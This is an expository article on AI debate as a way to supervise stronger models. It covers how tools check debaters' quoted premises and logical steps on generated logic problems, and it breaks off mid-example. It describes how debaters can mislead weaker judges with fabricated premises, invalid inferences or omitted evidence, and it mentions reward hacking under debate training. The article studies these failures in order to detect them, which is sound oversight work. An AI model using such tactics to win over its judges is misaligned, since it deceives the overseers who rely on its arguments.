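# Automatic checking of each step in AI debaters' written arguments

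## Debate, judges and logic problems generated by a program

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot easily answer alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually weaker than either model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers usually score debate experiments by verdict accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. If the question is a logic problem generated by a program, they can also check each premise and inference in the debaters' arguments.

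### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate in response to a limit on training with human feedback. A person can judge a robot's backflip without being able to do one, but may miss a subtle flaw in a model's answer to a hard question. In a debate, a second model could point out the flaw, the first could reply, and they could continue until they reached a point the person could judge.

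In the proposal, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries only to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because the agents follow one line of objection and reply instead of listing everything for and against each place.

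The case for the method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying agent loses to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training the agents against each other should make both more honest. Irving and his co-authors treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings but not others. In their small test, two agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, revealing six pixels between them to an image classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% after a debate.

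An arithmetical example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below 2ⁿ, and the judge can add and can test one number for primality but cannot count them all. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about n rounds a single number remains for the judge to test. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE (those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) by watching optimal debaters, but only problems in NP by checking a single model's answer. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since real debaters do not play optimally and real judges make mistakes.

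They applied the same narrowing to a proof thousands of pages long. Alice names the first lemma she thinks is false, Bob defends it, and they continue until they disagree about a single logical inference, which the judge can check without understanding the surrounding mathematics. They said it was an open question whether people would check such inferences reliably. They worried, among other things, about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by what one already believes rather than by its logic.

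### Weaker judges and the consultancy baseline

Testing debate requires debaters who know or can do more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters, many of them from a university debate team, read a short story, and showed the judge only their arguments and brief quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks that included mathematics and logic. Both experiments assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, whereas the agents in the 2018 proposal choose what to defend and may even agree.

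Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer before the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline. Their consultant defended the correct answer half the time and had twice the space per turn, so that the judge read as much argument as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. In that case, a rater who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true. Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of humans.

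Later results are mixed. In the 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer directly. They also conceded that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant defends something false half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap by having one model propose and defend its own solution. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairings of models and made no difference for the other two.

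Human judges seem to gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no improvement. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

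### The Fae problem

These figures all describe verdicts. To describe the arguments just as exactly, we need questions for which the acceptable premises and permitted inferences are fixed in advance. Synthetic proof problems meet this requirement because a program generates each one from formal facts and rules, so its answer and proof are known. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a dataset of such problems for studying how language models reason. One of its problems gives eight sentences, shown here with their logical forms. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

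| Sentence | Logical form |
|---|---|
| Each cat is a carnivore. | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) |
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) |
| Carnivores are mammals. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → mammal(x)) |
| All mammals are warm-blooded. | ∀x (mammal(x) → warm_blooded(x)) |
| Mammals are vertebrates. | ∀x (mammal(x) → vertebrate(x)) |
| Every vertebrate is an animal. | ∀x (vertebrate(x) → animal(x)) |
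| Animals are multicellular. | ∀x (animal(x) → multicellular(x)) |
| Fae is a cat. | cat(fae) |

These sentences are the context, and everyone takes them as true. The query is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The answer is "true", and the proof has two steps:

1. Fae is a cat, and each cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore.
2. Fae is a carnivore, and every carnivore is not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.

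A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given, such as "Fae is a cat". An inference, or step, draws a conclusion from premises or from earlier conclusions. "Fae is a carnivore" is the conclusion of the first step and the starting point of the second. Both steps use modus ponens, the rule that g(a) follows from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and f(a). The proof needs only three of the eight sentences, and the other five can lead to irrelevant steps.

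The program first builds a small hierarchy of concepts, places Fae somewhere in it, and moves up one link at a time until the proof has the required number of steps. It writes the sentences only after the proof is complete, using a simple grammar. A coin toss decides whether the query states the conclusion or its negation, so "true" and "false" are equally likely answers. The grammar is simple enough that a program can convert the sentences back into formulas, which makes automatic checking practical.

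Datasets of this kind grew out of work such as *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), which used facts and rules in templated English, generated from synthetic logic programs, and supplied every proof. PrOntoQA took the same approach but usually replaced real concepts with invented words such as "wumpus", so that a language model could not answer from what it had learned about real things such as cats.

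The Fae problem belongs to a variant that uses real words, which make the problems easier to read but also easier to answer without reading them. Saparov and He included the variant to measure that second effect. The best model they tested, a version of InstructGPT, did much better on problems that agreed with the real world, and its accuracy on those did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five. They attribute this to the model using background knowledge to skip steps.

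Such a problem is easy to turn into a debate. Kenton and colleagues took the correct reasoning that comes with each PrOntoQA question and made a false alternative by swapping "is" and "is not" in its statements. In the simplest debate about Fae, one model defends "Fae is not herbivorous" and the other defends "Fae is herbivorous". The judge has the same eight sentences as the debaters, so hidden evidence cannot explain a wrong verdict.

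### Sound arguments and three ways to fail

On a problem like this, the quality of an argument can be defined exactly. A premise is grounded if the context states it, and fabricated if a debater presents it as given although the context does not state it. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the premises it uses, meaning that the conclusion is true under every interpretation of the symbols that makes those premises true. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out this standard logical definition. A sound argument has only grounded premises and valid steps, and it ends in the answer being defended.

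Each of the following arguments could come from the debater on the correct side, and each is unsound.

- Fabricated premise: Fae hunts mice, and nothing that hunts mice is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.
- Invalid step: Fae is a cat, and animals are multicellular, so Fae is not herbivorous.
- Valid chain to the wrong place: Fae is a cat and therefore a carnivore, and as a carnivore Fae is a mammal.

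The mouse argument reasons correctly, but from premises that are not in the context. The multicellular argument quotes the context accurately and reaches a true conclusion, but the two sentences it quotes do not support that conclusion. The mammal argument contains no false statements or bad inferences, but it never gets to herbivores. A judge may not notice this gap if the debater confidently states the answer afterwards.

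Researchers who check the reasoning of single models make similar distinctions. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies fabricated premises as a failure to respect the input, and conclusions that do not follow from their cited premises as a failure of deduction. Saparov and He's scheme for grading proof steps has several categories, including "misleading" for a valid step that leaves the path to the goal. Separating fabricated premises from invalid steps is useful because a program can find a fabricated premise by comparing it with the context, but needs some form of logical inference to find an invalid step.

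As long as the context does not contradict itself, a sound argument always ends in the correct answer, because each of its steps must be true if the context is true. The debater who says that Fae is herbivorous therefore cannot make a sound argument, and whenever that debater wins, the judge has accepted a bad one. The debater on the correct side can win with a sound argument or with any of the three bad ones above.

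### Correct verdicts on bad arguments

Language models can reach right answers through invalid reasoning. Zheng and colleagues give an example from ProofWriter in which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o both reached the correct conclusion, but only GPT-4o's derivation was valid. GPT-3.5-Turbo introduced unsupported information at two steps and contradicted the premises at another, and its reasoning did not support the conclusion, though the prose was fluent enough to hide this. A benchmark that scores only final answers would give both models the same mark, and Wu and colleagues note that most logic benchmarks score this way.

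There is some evidence that this matters less than one might fear. Across 48 experiments, Saparov and He found that accuracy on the final answer tracked the share of correct proofs fairly well when they accepted proofs that skipped steps or used additional valid rules, but poorly under a stricter standard. However, their models had no opponent and no assigned answer. A debater must argue for its side whether or not it has found a proof, so there is less reason to expect a correct answer to come with sound reasoning.

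Debate researchers who have examined arguments closely have tended to start from the judge's mistakes. In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were on PrOntoQA, and logical errors by the judge explained 11 of those failures. This kind of review leaves out debates in which the judge made the same sort of error but still chose correctly.

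The same omission occurs in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a critic arguing against its solutions and a weaker model judging. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer than in training without a critic. But the judge's task was to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was, so a judge that did this perfectly would reward a broken derivation with the right answer as much as a sound one. Elasky and colleagues warn that endorsing wrong answers teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Endorsing right answers with flawed arguments, which counts as a success here, could plausibly teach the same lesson.

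Suppose two judges each decide 100 debates about problems like Fae's, and each picks the correct answer in 80, so both have a verdict accuracy of 80%. In those 80 debates, all the winning arguments are sound for the first judge, but only 30 are for the second. The other 50 use fabricated premises or invalid steps, or never reach the answer.

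## Checking that quoted premises appear in the problem

Debate researchers first wrote programs to catch fabricated premises when they ran reading comprehension experiments in which the judge could not see the story. Without these programs, the judge would have had to trust the debaters' account of what was in it.

### Exact matching in reading comprehension

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotation from the story. The judge saw certified text highlighted in yellow, and a side panel listed the quotations in the order they appear in the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and an average debate between humans revealed only 3.5% of the story.

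Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a quotation tool for language models that argued about stories from the same dataset. The debater puts each quotation between tags. A program converts the quotation and the story to lower case, removes the punctuation, and checks whether the quotation appears in the story as one continuous passage. It then replaces the debater's tags with tags that mark the quotation as verified or unverified. If the debater leaves out the tags, the program doesn't check the quotation, and the judge is supposed to treat it as unverified.

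With this tool, language-model judges who never saw the story reached 76% accuracy and human judges reached 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. Khan and his co-authors limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. The judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also depends on quotations, since it can read only the parts of the story that the debaters select.

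In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues adopted the tool for the three tasks that had a source article. They asked models for "passages" instead of "quotes" because models asked for quotes often copied what a character said, and found nothing to quote in articles without characters.

One of their transcripts shows how strict exact matching can be. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, named Alice and Bob, debate whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The correct answer is no. Alice, who argues that they are the same, quotes a sentence about the common bile duct, replacing some words in the middle with an ellipsis. The rest of her quotation describes the duct as "formed by the union of the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct". Bob quotes the same words as part of a longer passage with no ellipsis. The program marks both passages as unverified.

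The ellipsis in Alice's passage is enough to explain why it failed, since it joins pieces of text that are not next to each other. Kenton and his co-authors do not explain why Bob's failed, but a single missing or altered word would have been enough. Two opponents are unlikely to have invented the same clause, so both quotations were probably close to the original. Yet both received the same mark as a complete invention would have, and the judge was told to distrust anything with that mark. The judge was therefore not supposed to rely on Bob's passage, even though it settled the question.

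Exact matching can also accept quotations that it should reject. If a story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain was dead", a debater can quote "the captain was dead" and the program will verify it. Stripping punctuation adds another problem because it removes the boundaries between sentences. In the Fae problem, "Every carnivore is not herbivorous" comes just before "Carnivores are mammals", so the program would verify the quotation "Herbivorous carnivores are mammals".

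### Matching by logical form

Kenton and his co-authors did not use the tool on tasks without an article, including the PrOntoQA logic problems. But these problems allow a much better check, because a program can compare formulas instead of strings of characters.

For the Fae problem, the checker first parses the eight sentences of the context into formulas and stores them. When a debater presents a premise as given, the checker parses that too. It treats "cat" and "cats" as the same predicate, and it reads "each cat", "every cat", "all cats" and plain "cats" as meaning every cat. If the resulting formula matches one of the stored eight, the premise is grounded. Otherwise, it is fabricated. Sentences that the parser cannot handle need a separate label, since a debater can phrase something oddly without making it up.

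Here are four premises that a debater might present as quotations from the context:

| Debater's premise | Logical form | Exact match | Formula match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are carnivores. | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) | fails | passes |
| Carnivores are cats. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → cat(x)) | fails | fails |
| Every carnivore is herbivorous. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → herbivorous(x)) | fails | fails |
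| Vertebrates are herbivorous. | ∀x (vertebrate(x) → herbivorous(x)) | fails | fails |

"Cats are carnivores" is a fair paraphrase of "Each cat is a carnivore". It passes because the two sentences have the same formula, although its exact words don't appear in the context.

"Carnivores are cats" reverses the rule. It contains the same three words as the paraphrase, so a program that counted shared words could not tell them apart, but its formula has the two predicates swapped. Most people would notice this mistake because they know that dogs eat meat too, but such knowledge would not help them with the invented words that PrOntoQA normally uses.

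"Every carnivore is herbivorous" keeps four of the five words of a sentence in the context but drops the negation. The debater on the wrong side can then argue that Fae is a cat, therefore a carnivore, and therefore herbivorous. Both steps are valid, so a program that checked only the inferences would find no error. Loosening exact matching enough to accept Bob's passage about the bile duct might also make the program accept this altered premise.

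The rule "vertebrates are herbivorous" is invented, but it uses only concepts from the problem. With it, a debater can argue that Fae is a cat, so a carnivore, so a mammal, so a vertebrate, and so herbivorous. Four of the five premises are genuine and all four steps are valid. A judge who checked a few premises at random could easily miss the invented one.

Some true statements also fail the formula match. "Cats are mammals" follows from two sentences in the context, but the context does not state it. By the strict definition, a debater who presents it as given has fabricated a premise, though a harmless one. Accepting every premise that follows from the context would let a debater offer the answer as evidence for itself, because "Fae is not herbivorous" also follows from the context. A more careful checker would keep the strict match and then run a proof search on the premises that fail,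 to count true but unstated premises separately from invented ones.

### Genuine quotations in bad arguments

Even a perfect premise check doesn't test whether a debater's conclusion follows from the premises. In the bile-duct debate, Alice argued that the cystic duct and the common bile duct are the same structure because the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct. Her argument would have been just as bad if the program had verified the passage.

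A debater defending "Fae is herbivorous" could likewise quote all eight sentences accurately and then state the answer without deriving it from them. Every quotation would pass the check, including "Animals are multicellular", which has no bearing on what Fae eats.

The check also cannot detect when a debater leaves out a decisive fact, which is a common reason for wrong verdicts in reading comprehension. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants still provided about 402 characters of new quoted text per round, compared with 362 from the two human debaters together. In the debates that the judge got wrong, the more common problem was that the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed, which happened in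 46% of them.

Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged language models. In consultancy, the judge failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the wrong verdicts. In debate, the correct debater chose quotations poorly in 67% of the wrong verdicts, and the difficulty of supporting some answers with any quotation contributed to 26%. These percentages overlap because a wrong verdict could have several causes in both studies.

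In the Fae problem the judge has all eight sentences, but a debater can still steer attention away from one of them. A researcher can detect this by counting how many of the proof's three sentences each debater quoted. This would identify a debater who never mentions that every carnivore is not herbivorous, even if all the debater's quotations were genuine. The count would be harder to interpret on problems with several proofs, where an argument can leave out a sentence from one proof because it follows another.

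### What judges do with the tags

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and his co-authors ran three versions of their experiment, in which debaters could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. Judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Khan and his co-authors attribute this to free prose making it easier to lie for the wrong answer. They kept the combined version for their main experiments because it is more natural to read. Their human judges also seem to have relied on quotations, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly used quotations to decide.

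Kenton and colleagues saw this result as a weakness of the experiment. It suggests that most of the judge's accuracy came from verified quotations rather than the arguing, and they thought a tool for verifying quotations might be unrealistic when humans supervise much stronger AI systems. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rely on checkable evidence, such as trusted publications, simulators or experimental data, but they concede that a model may also have information that no tool can easily verify.

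The objection is a good reason not to credit debate itself with all of the accuracy in these experiments. If the judge sees the checker's results, the experiment is partly a test of the tags. The objection matters less if researchers use the checker only to measure debates, because the program can then examine the transcript after the verdict and the judge never has to see the results.

The comparison between quotations and arguments cannot show how large that part is, because it changed what the debaters wrote. Another of Khan's tests comes closer. For 150 questions, the researchers removed the tags from one debater's quotations in the transcripts or changed them from "verified" to "unverified". With their first instructions to the judge, these changes made little difference, and the judge believed unverified quotations as much as verified ones. After they rewrote the instructions to explain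 the tags more explicitly, accuracy was high when they marked the incorrect debater's quotations as unverified and low when they marked the correct debater's that way.

The quotations' wording had not changed, so the judge was following the tags. That is sensible for a judge who cannot read the story, but it means a wrong tag can produce a wrong verdict, as might have happened to Bob.

A judge in the Fae problem can look up every premise, but might stop doing so if a program appears to have done it already. Elasky and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They measured how often judges who reached correct verdicts had verified the solution themselves. When gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B, the figure was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where a critic was present. In another pairing it fell from 67% to 53%. Verdict quality did not change in either case, so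 accuracy alone would not have revealed that the judges were checking less. The other three pairings showed no such drop, and a critic differs from a tag, so these results are only a reason to test for the effect.

An experiment on fabricated premises therefore needs to run the judge with the tags hidden as well as shown. Suppose one debater in each of 100 debates uses the invented rule about vertebrates, and the judge sides with that debater in 40 debates when the tags are hidden and in 5 when they are shown. The first number measures how well the judge detects a fabricated premise without help, and the second measures how well it responds to a correct warning. Reporting only the second would make the judge look much better at detecting fabrication than it is.

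Both runs should use the same transcripts, because the tool also affects how debaters argue. In Khan's experiment, the debaters knew about the check and could see the tags on quotations from earlier rounds. For the stronger debaters, a model wrote up to 32 drafts of each argument, the program tagged the quotations in every draft, and a second model picked the draft it rated most persuasive. Debaters improved in this way used more verified quotations on average. To measure how often debaters fabricate premises when they do not expect a check, researchers need another set of debates in which the instructions never mention the tool and the program runs only after the debate ends.

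## Checking each inference with a parser and a proof search

Saparov and He wrote a program that checks inferences as well as premises in arguments about PrOntoQA problems by searching for a proof of every line. They built it to grade the reasoning of single models, so using it on debaters requires a few changes.

### Two rules and a proof search

The program works with two rules of deduction:

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
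|---|---|---|
| Ax (for "axiom") | A, if the context states A | The context states that Fae is a cat, so an argument can state it too. |
| Hop | from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), conclude g(a) | Fae is a cat and each cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore. |

The Hop rule is modus ponens. Quoting a sentence also counts as a step, because it uses the Ax rule. The full proof that Fae is not herbivorous therefore has five steps: three quotations and two hops.

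The program takes the context, the argument and a reference proof, which the generator saved when it created the problem. It parses all three into formulas with the grammar that produced the sentences. The program then goes through the argument one line at a time:

```
CHECK(context, reference proof, argument)
  parse all the sentences into formulas
  established = empty list
  for each line of the argument:
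      search for a proof of the line with PROVE
      if there is none, or the line does not parse:
          mark the line invalid
      otherwise:
          record the premises used and the number of steps
          add the line to established
          if the line starts from a fact in the reference proof
             but is not in the reference proof itself:
              mark the line misleading
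  accept the argument if established contains
     the last conclusion of the reference proof
```

The search works backwards from the line it is trying to prove:

```
PROVE(goal)
  if the goal is in established: 0 steps
  if the goal is in the context: 1 step (Ax)
  if the goal is a fact about an individual c:
      for each rule "every F is a G" where "c is a G" is the goal:
          PROVE that c is an F
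          if that succeeds, the number of steps is
              the steps for "c is an F"
              + 1 if the argument has not stated the rule (Ax)
              + 1 for applying the rule (Hop)
  if the goal is itself a rule "every F is a G":
      look for a chain of rules in the context from F to G
  otherwise: no proof
```

This pseudocode follows the paper's definitions and its examples about Fae. The paper's printed version counts steps slightly differently and, read literally, would not reproduce all of those examples.

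Suppose an argument so far contains only "Fae is a cat" and its next line is "Fae is a mammal". The program looks for a rule that ends in "mammal" and finds "Carnivores are mammals", so it has to prove that Fae is a carnivore. It then finds "Each cat is a carnivore", which requires that Fae is a cat, and that line is already in the argument. The new line is provable in four steps, because the program had to supply two rules and apply both.

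A line that fails is not added to the list of established statements, so no later line can use it. The whole argument passes if it reaches the last conclusion of the reference proof. In a debate, the target should instead be the answer the debater defends. The reference proof is then useful only for the debater on the correct side, since the other answer has no proof.

### Validity, atomicity and utility

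Saparov and He rate each line on three dimensions.

A line is strictly valid if Ax and Hop are enough to prove it, and broadly valid if the proof needs a further rule of logic. The check includes only one such rule, which joins two general statements: from ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and ∀x (g(x) → h(x)), conclude ∀x (f(x) → h(x)). This rule makes "Cats are mammals" broadly valid, because the context implies it but does not state it. Any other line is invalid.

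A line is atomic if deriving it takes exactly one application of a rule. It is non-atomic if the argument skipped something, either an intermediate conclusion or just the sentence that states the rule.

Utility is about direction. A line is misleading if it starts from the reference proof and leaves it. Otherwise Saparov and He call it correct. Here is how they rate the last line of some short arguments about Fae:

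| Argument | Rating of the last line |
|---|---|
| Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Fae is a carnivore. | strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore. | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a mammal. | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Fae is a cat. Every cat is not herbivorous. | broadly valid, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid |

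A researcher can make the program stricter by limiting which lines may join the established list. The strictest standard admits only lines that are strictly valid, atomic and correct, which Saparov and He call canonical. They also tried looser standards that allow skipped steps, broadly valid steps, or both.

### A wrong argument about Alex

One of their examples shows how the program handles a bad argument. The context has eighteen sentences about invented creatures, and the query is whether Alex is hot. Alex is a zumpus, and a chain of rules leads from zumpuses through tumpuses, wumpuses and impuses to dumpuses. Dumpuses are not hot, so the answer is "false". The context also contains the decoy "Every yumpus is hot". Without such decoys, a model could guess the answer by checking whether the context contains "hot" or "not hot".

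InstructGPT wrote 21 lines and answered "true". Running the program on them by hand gives these results:

| Line | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | From "Alex is a zumpus" to "Alex is a dumpus", with each rule quoted | valid |
| 10 | Dumpuses are vumpuses. | valid, in the context |
| 11 | Alex is a vumpus. | valid, but misleading |
| 12 | Every vumpus is a numpus. | valid, in the context |
| 13 | Alex is a numpus. | valid |
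| 14 | Numpuses are jompuses. | invalid |
| 15 | Alex is a jompus. | invalid |
| 16 | Jompuses are rompuses. | valid, in the context |
| 17 | Alex is a rompus. | invalid |
| 18 | Rompuses are zumpuses. | valid, in the context |
| 19 | Alex is a zumpus. | valid, in the context |
| 20 | Zumpuses are feisty. | valid, in the context |
| 21 | Alex is feisty. | valid |

By line 9, the model needed only one more rule, "Every dumpus is not hot", to finish. It wrote "Dumpuses are vumpuses" instead. That rule is also in the context, so the next line is valid, but it leads away from the answer. Line 13 moves even further away but isn't counted as misleading, because it starts from a fact that is already outside the reference proof. The number of misleading lines therefore counts how often the argument leaves the reference proof, and is a poor measure of how much of the argument is irrelevant.

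Numpuses are at the top of the hierarchy, so no rule in the context leads from them to anything else. When the program tests "Numpuses are jompuses", it finds neither that rule nor a chain of rules that would imply it. The model's rule is fabricated, and it leads from the top of the hierarchy back to the bottom. The program marks the line invalid, just as it would a bad inference. To tell the two errors apart, a researcher also needs to know whether the debater presented the line as given or as a conclusion.

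The last line is true but does not answer the query. The program rejects the argument because "Alex is not hot" never appears, although 18 of the 21 lines pass. If a debater had made this argument for "Alex is hot", a judge who checked one line at random would have had only a one-in-seven chance of finding an invalid line.

### First errors and the errors they cause

Three lines of the argument about Alex fail the check, but the model made only one invalid inference. "Alex is a jompus" would follow if numpuses were jompuses, and "Alex is a rompus" would then follow from that.

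In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) name this difference. A native error is a mistake in the step itself, while an accumulation error is a step that would be fine on its own but rests on an earlier mistake. In their method, a language model first identifies which earlier steps each step depends on (its premises), then checks the step against those alone. The program then follows these dependencies to find steps that inherited an error. On mathematics problems, checking each step against only its premises identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than showing the model the whole solution.

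On PrOntoQA problems, the program can make the same distinction by keeping a second list of everything the debater has claimed so far, including the lines that failed. If a line can be proved from this list but not from the list of established lines, its failure is inherited from an earlier error. "Numpuses are jompuses" cannot be proved from either list, so it is the first error. The claims that Alex is a jompus and that Alex is a rompus can be proved only from the second list, so their failures are inherited.

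Without this distinction, a count of failed lines would be a poor measure of how often debaters make mistakes. A debater who invents one rule and builds ten lines on it would score worse than a debater who invents three rules and drops each immediately.

Line 19, "Alex is a zumpus", is harder to classify. It comes straight after "Alex is a rompus" and "Rompuses are zumpuses", so a reader would take it as their consequence and say that it inherits the error. But it is also a premise in the context, so the program passes it. Whether the line counts as an error depends on which premises it should have to follow from.

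### Cited or available premises

Saparov and He test each line against the whole context and every conclusion established so far. *VeriCoT* (2025) similarly uses a solver to test whether each step follows from what the earlier steps established. Zheng and colleagues use the theorem prover Vampire to test each step against the original premises.

This choice works well for finding false statements, but it makes the check too lenient for a debater on the correct side. Suppose the debater's whole argument is "Fae is not herbivorous". The program finds a proof in the context and adds the line to the established list. The line is also the last conclusion of the reference proof, so the program accepts the argument, even though the debater gave no reasons and the program supplied all five steps of the proof. The bad argument from multicellular animals passes in the same way, since the program ignores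 the irrelevant sentence and finds the right ones itself.

Requiring atomic steps would stop this. But Saparov and He found that the standards that best match answer accuracy are those that allow skipped steps. Stating the correct conclusion is enough to pass those standards, so some of the match may come from how they are defined.

The alternative is to test each step only against the premises the debater cited for it. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, had language models write proofs in which each step lists its supports by number, and used the theorem prover Prover9 to test whether the step followed from them. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, use a similar format. They also require each step to depend on fewer than five others, so that a model cannot hide a long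 argument in one step.

The two tests can disagree in both directions:

| Step | From cited premises | From the context |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore, and every carnivore is not herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous. | passes | passes |
| Fae is a cat, and animals are multicellular, so Fae is not herbivorous. | fails | passes |
| Fae is a vertebrate, and vertebrates are herbivorous, so Fae is herbivorous. | passes | fails |
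| Fae is a cat, and animals are multicellular, so Fae is herbivorous. | fails | fails |

Running both tests separates the bad reason in the second row from the invented premise in the third, at little cost.

Ordinary arguments often fail the test on cited premises because people leave out what seems obvious. "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore" fails because the debater has not cited the rule about cats. Canoğlu and Qara found that the prover rejected 2.8% of steps that applied modus ponens once, but between 21.5% and 28.7% of steps that compressed several inferences or restated something in other words. Failures can therefore range from steps that omit an obvious premise to complete non sequiturs. Counting the steps the program needs to fill the gap from the context helps to distinguish them. The program has to add one step for the missing rule about cats, but most of the proof for the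 argument from multicellular animals.

A general theorem prover creates another problem, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A debater could cite the genuine premise "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", the invented premise "Every carnivore is herbivorous", and the fact that Fae is a carnivore. The prover would then accept the conclusion that Fae is a fish.

A general prover can derive any conclusion from contradictory premises, and in practice such contradictions arise by accident. After checking the individual steps, Canoğlu and Qara's system retries problems that the model answered "uncertain". These retries produced 52 wrong answers, 41 of them from contradictory formulas, for example after the translation had read an exclusive "either … or" as an inclusive one. Saparov and He's search does not have this weakness, since it can only reach a conclusion through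 a rule that ends in that conclusion. A checker that uses a general prover should first test whether the cited premises are consistent.

### Invalid lines beside a valid proof

Under Saparov and He's definition, an argument is correct if it contains a path of acceptable steps from the context to the target. Lines off that path can be invalid. The following argument passes:

> Fae hunts mice. Fae is a cat. Each cat is a carnivore. Fae is a carnivore. Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.

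This argument is unsound by the definition given earlier because its first line is fabricated, even though the proof does not use that line. Chen and colleagues likewise count a chain of reasoning as fully verified only if every step passes.

Zheng and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Their program first labels each line as true, false or unknown, depending on whether the premises prove it, refute it or do neither. These labels are already more informative than a plain "invalid". For example, "Fae hunts mice" is unknown, but "Vertebrates are herbivorous" is false because Fae is a vertebrate that is not herbivorous.

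To look for a proof, the program then goes through the true lines in order and keeps each one that does not already follow from those it has kept. If the kept lines together imply the correct answer, the argument contains a valid path. Arguments with the right answer therefore fall into four groups:

| | Contains a valid path | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| All lines true | T1 | T3 |
| Some lines false or unknown | T2 | T4 |

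The argument with the mice belongs in T2. The valid chain that stops at "Fae is a mammal" belongs in T3 if the model then answers correctly.

To test the classification, Zheng and colleagues altered correct proofs for 200 problems by inserting false statements, removing key steps or both, to produce 50 examples of each group. Their program correctly classified all the examples in T1, T2 and T3, and 96% of those in T4. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same chains directly, correctly classified between 72% and 90% of each group. It often rejected correct steps or misjudged whether the steps were enough to support the conclusion.

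The better criterion for debate depends on what researchers want to find out. They can reasonably ignore the line about mice if they want to know whether a debater had a proof. But the judge may have found such a vivid, memorable line the most convincing part of the argument, so researchers have to count it if they want to know whether judges reward fabrication. It is best to store the result for each line and apply both criteria afterwards.

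### Compound conditions

PrOntoQA problems are unusually easy to check. Every rule has one condition, every problem has one proof, and the rules never form a loop. ProofWriter problems have none of these guarantees. Tafjord and colleagues give an example with eight sentences:

- Erin is young.
- Charlie is big.
- Dave is white.
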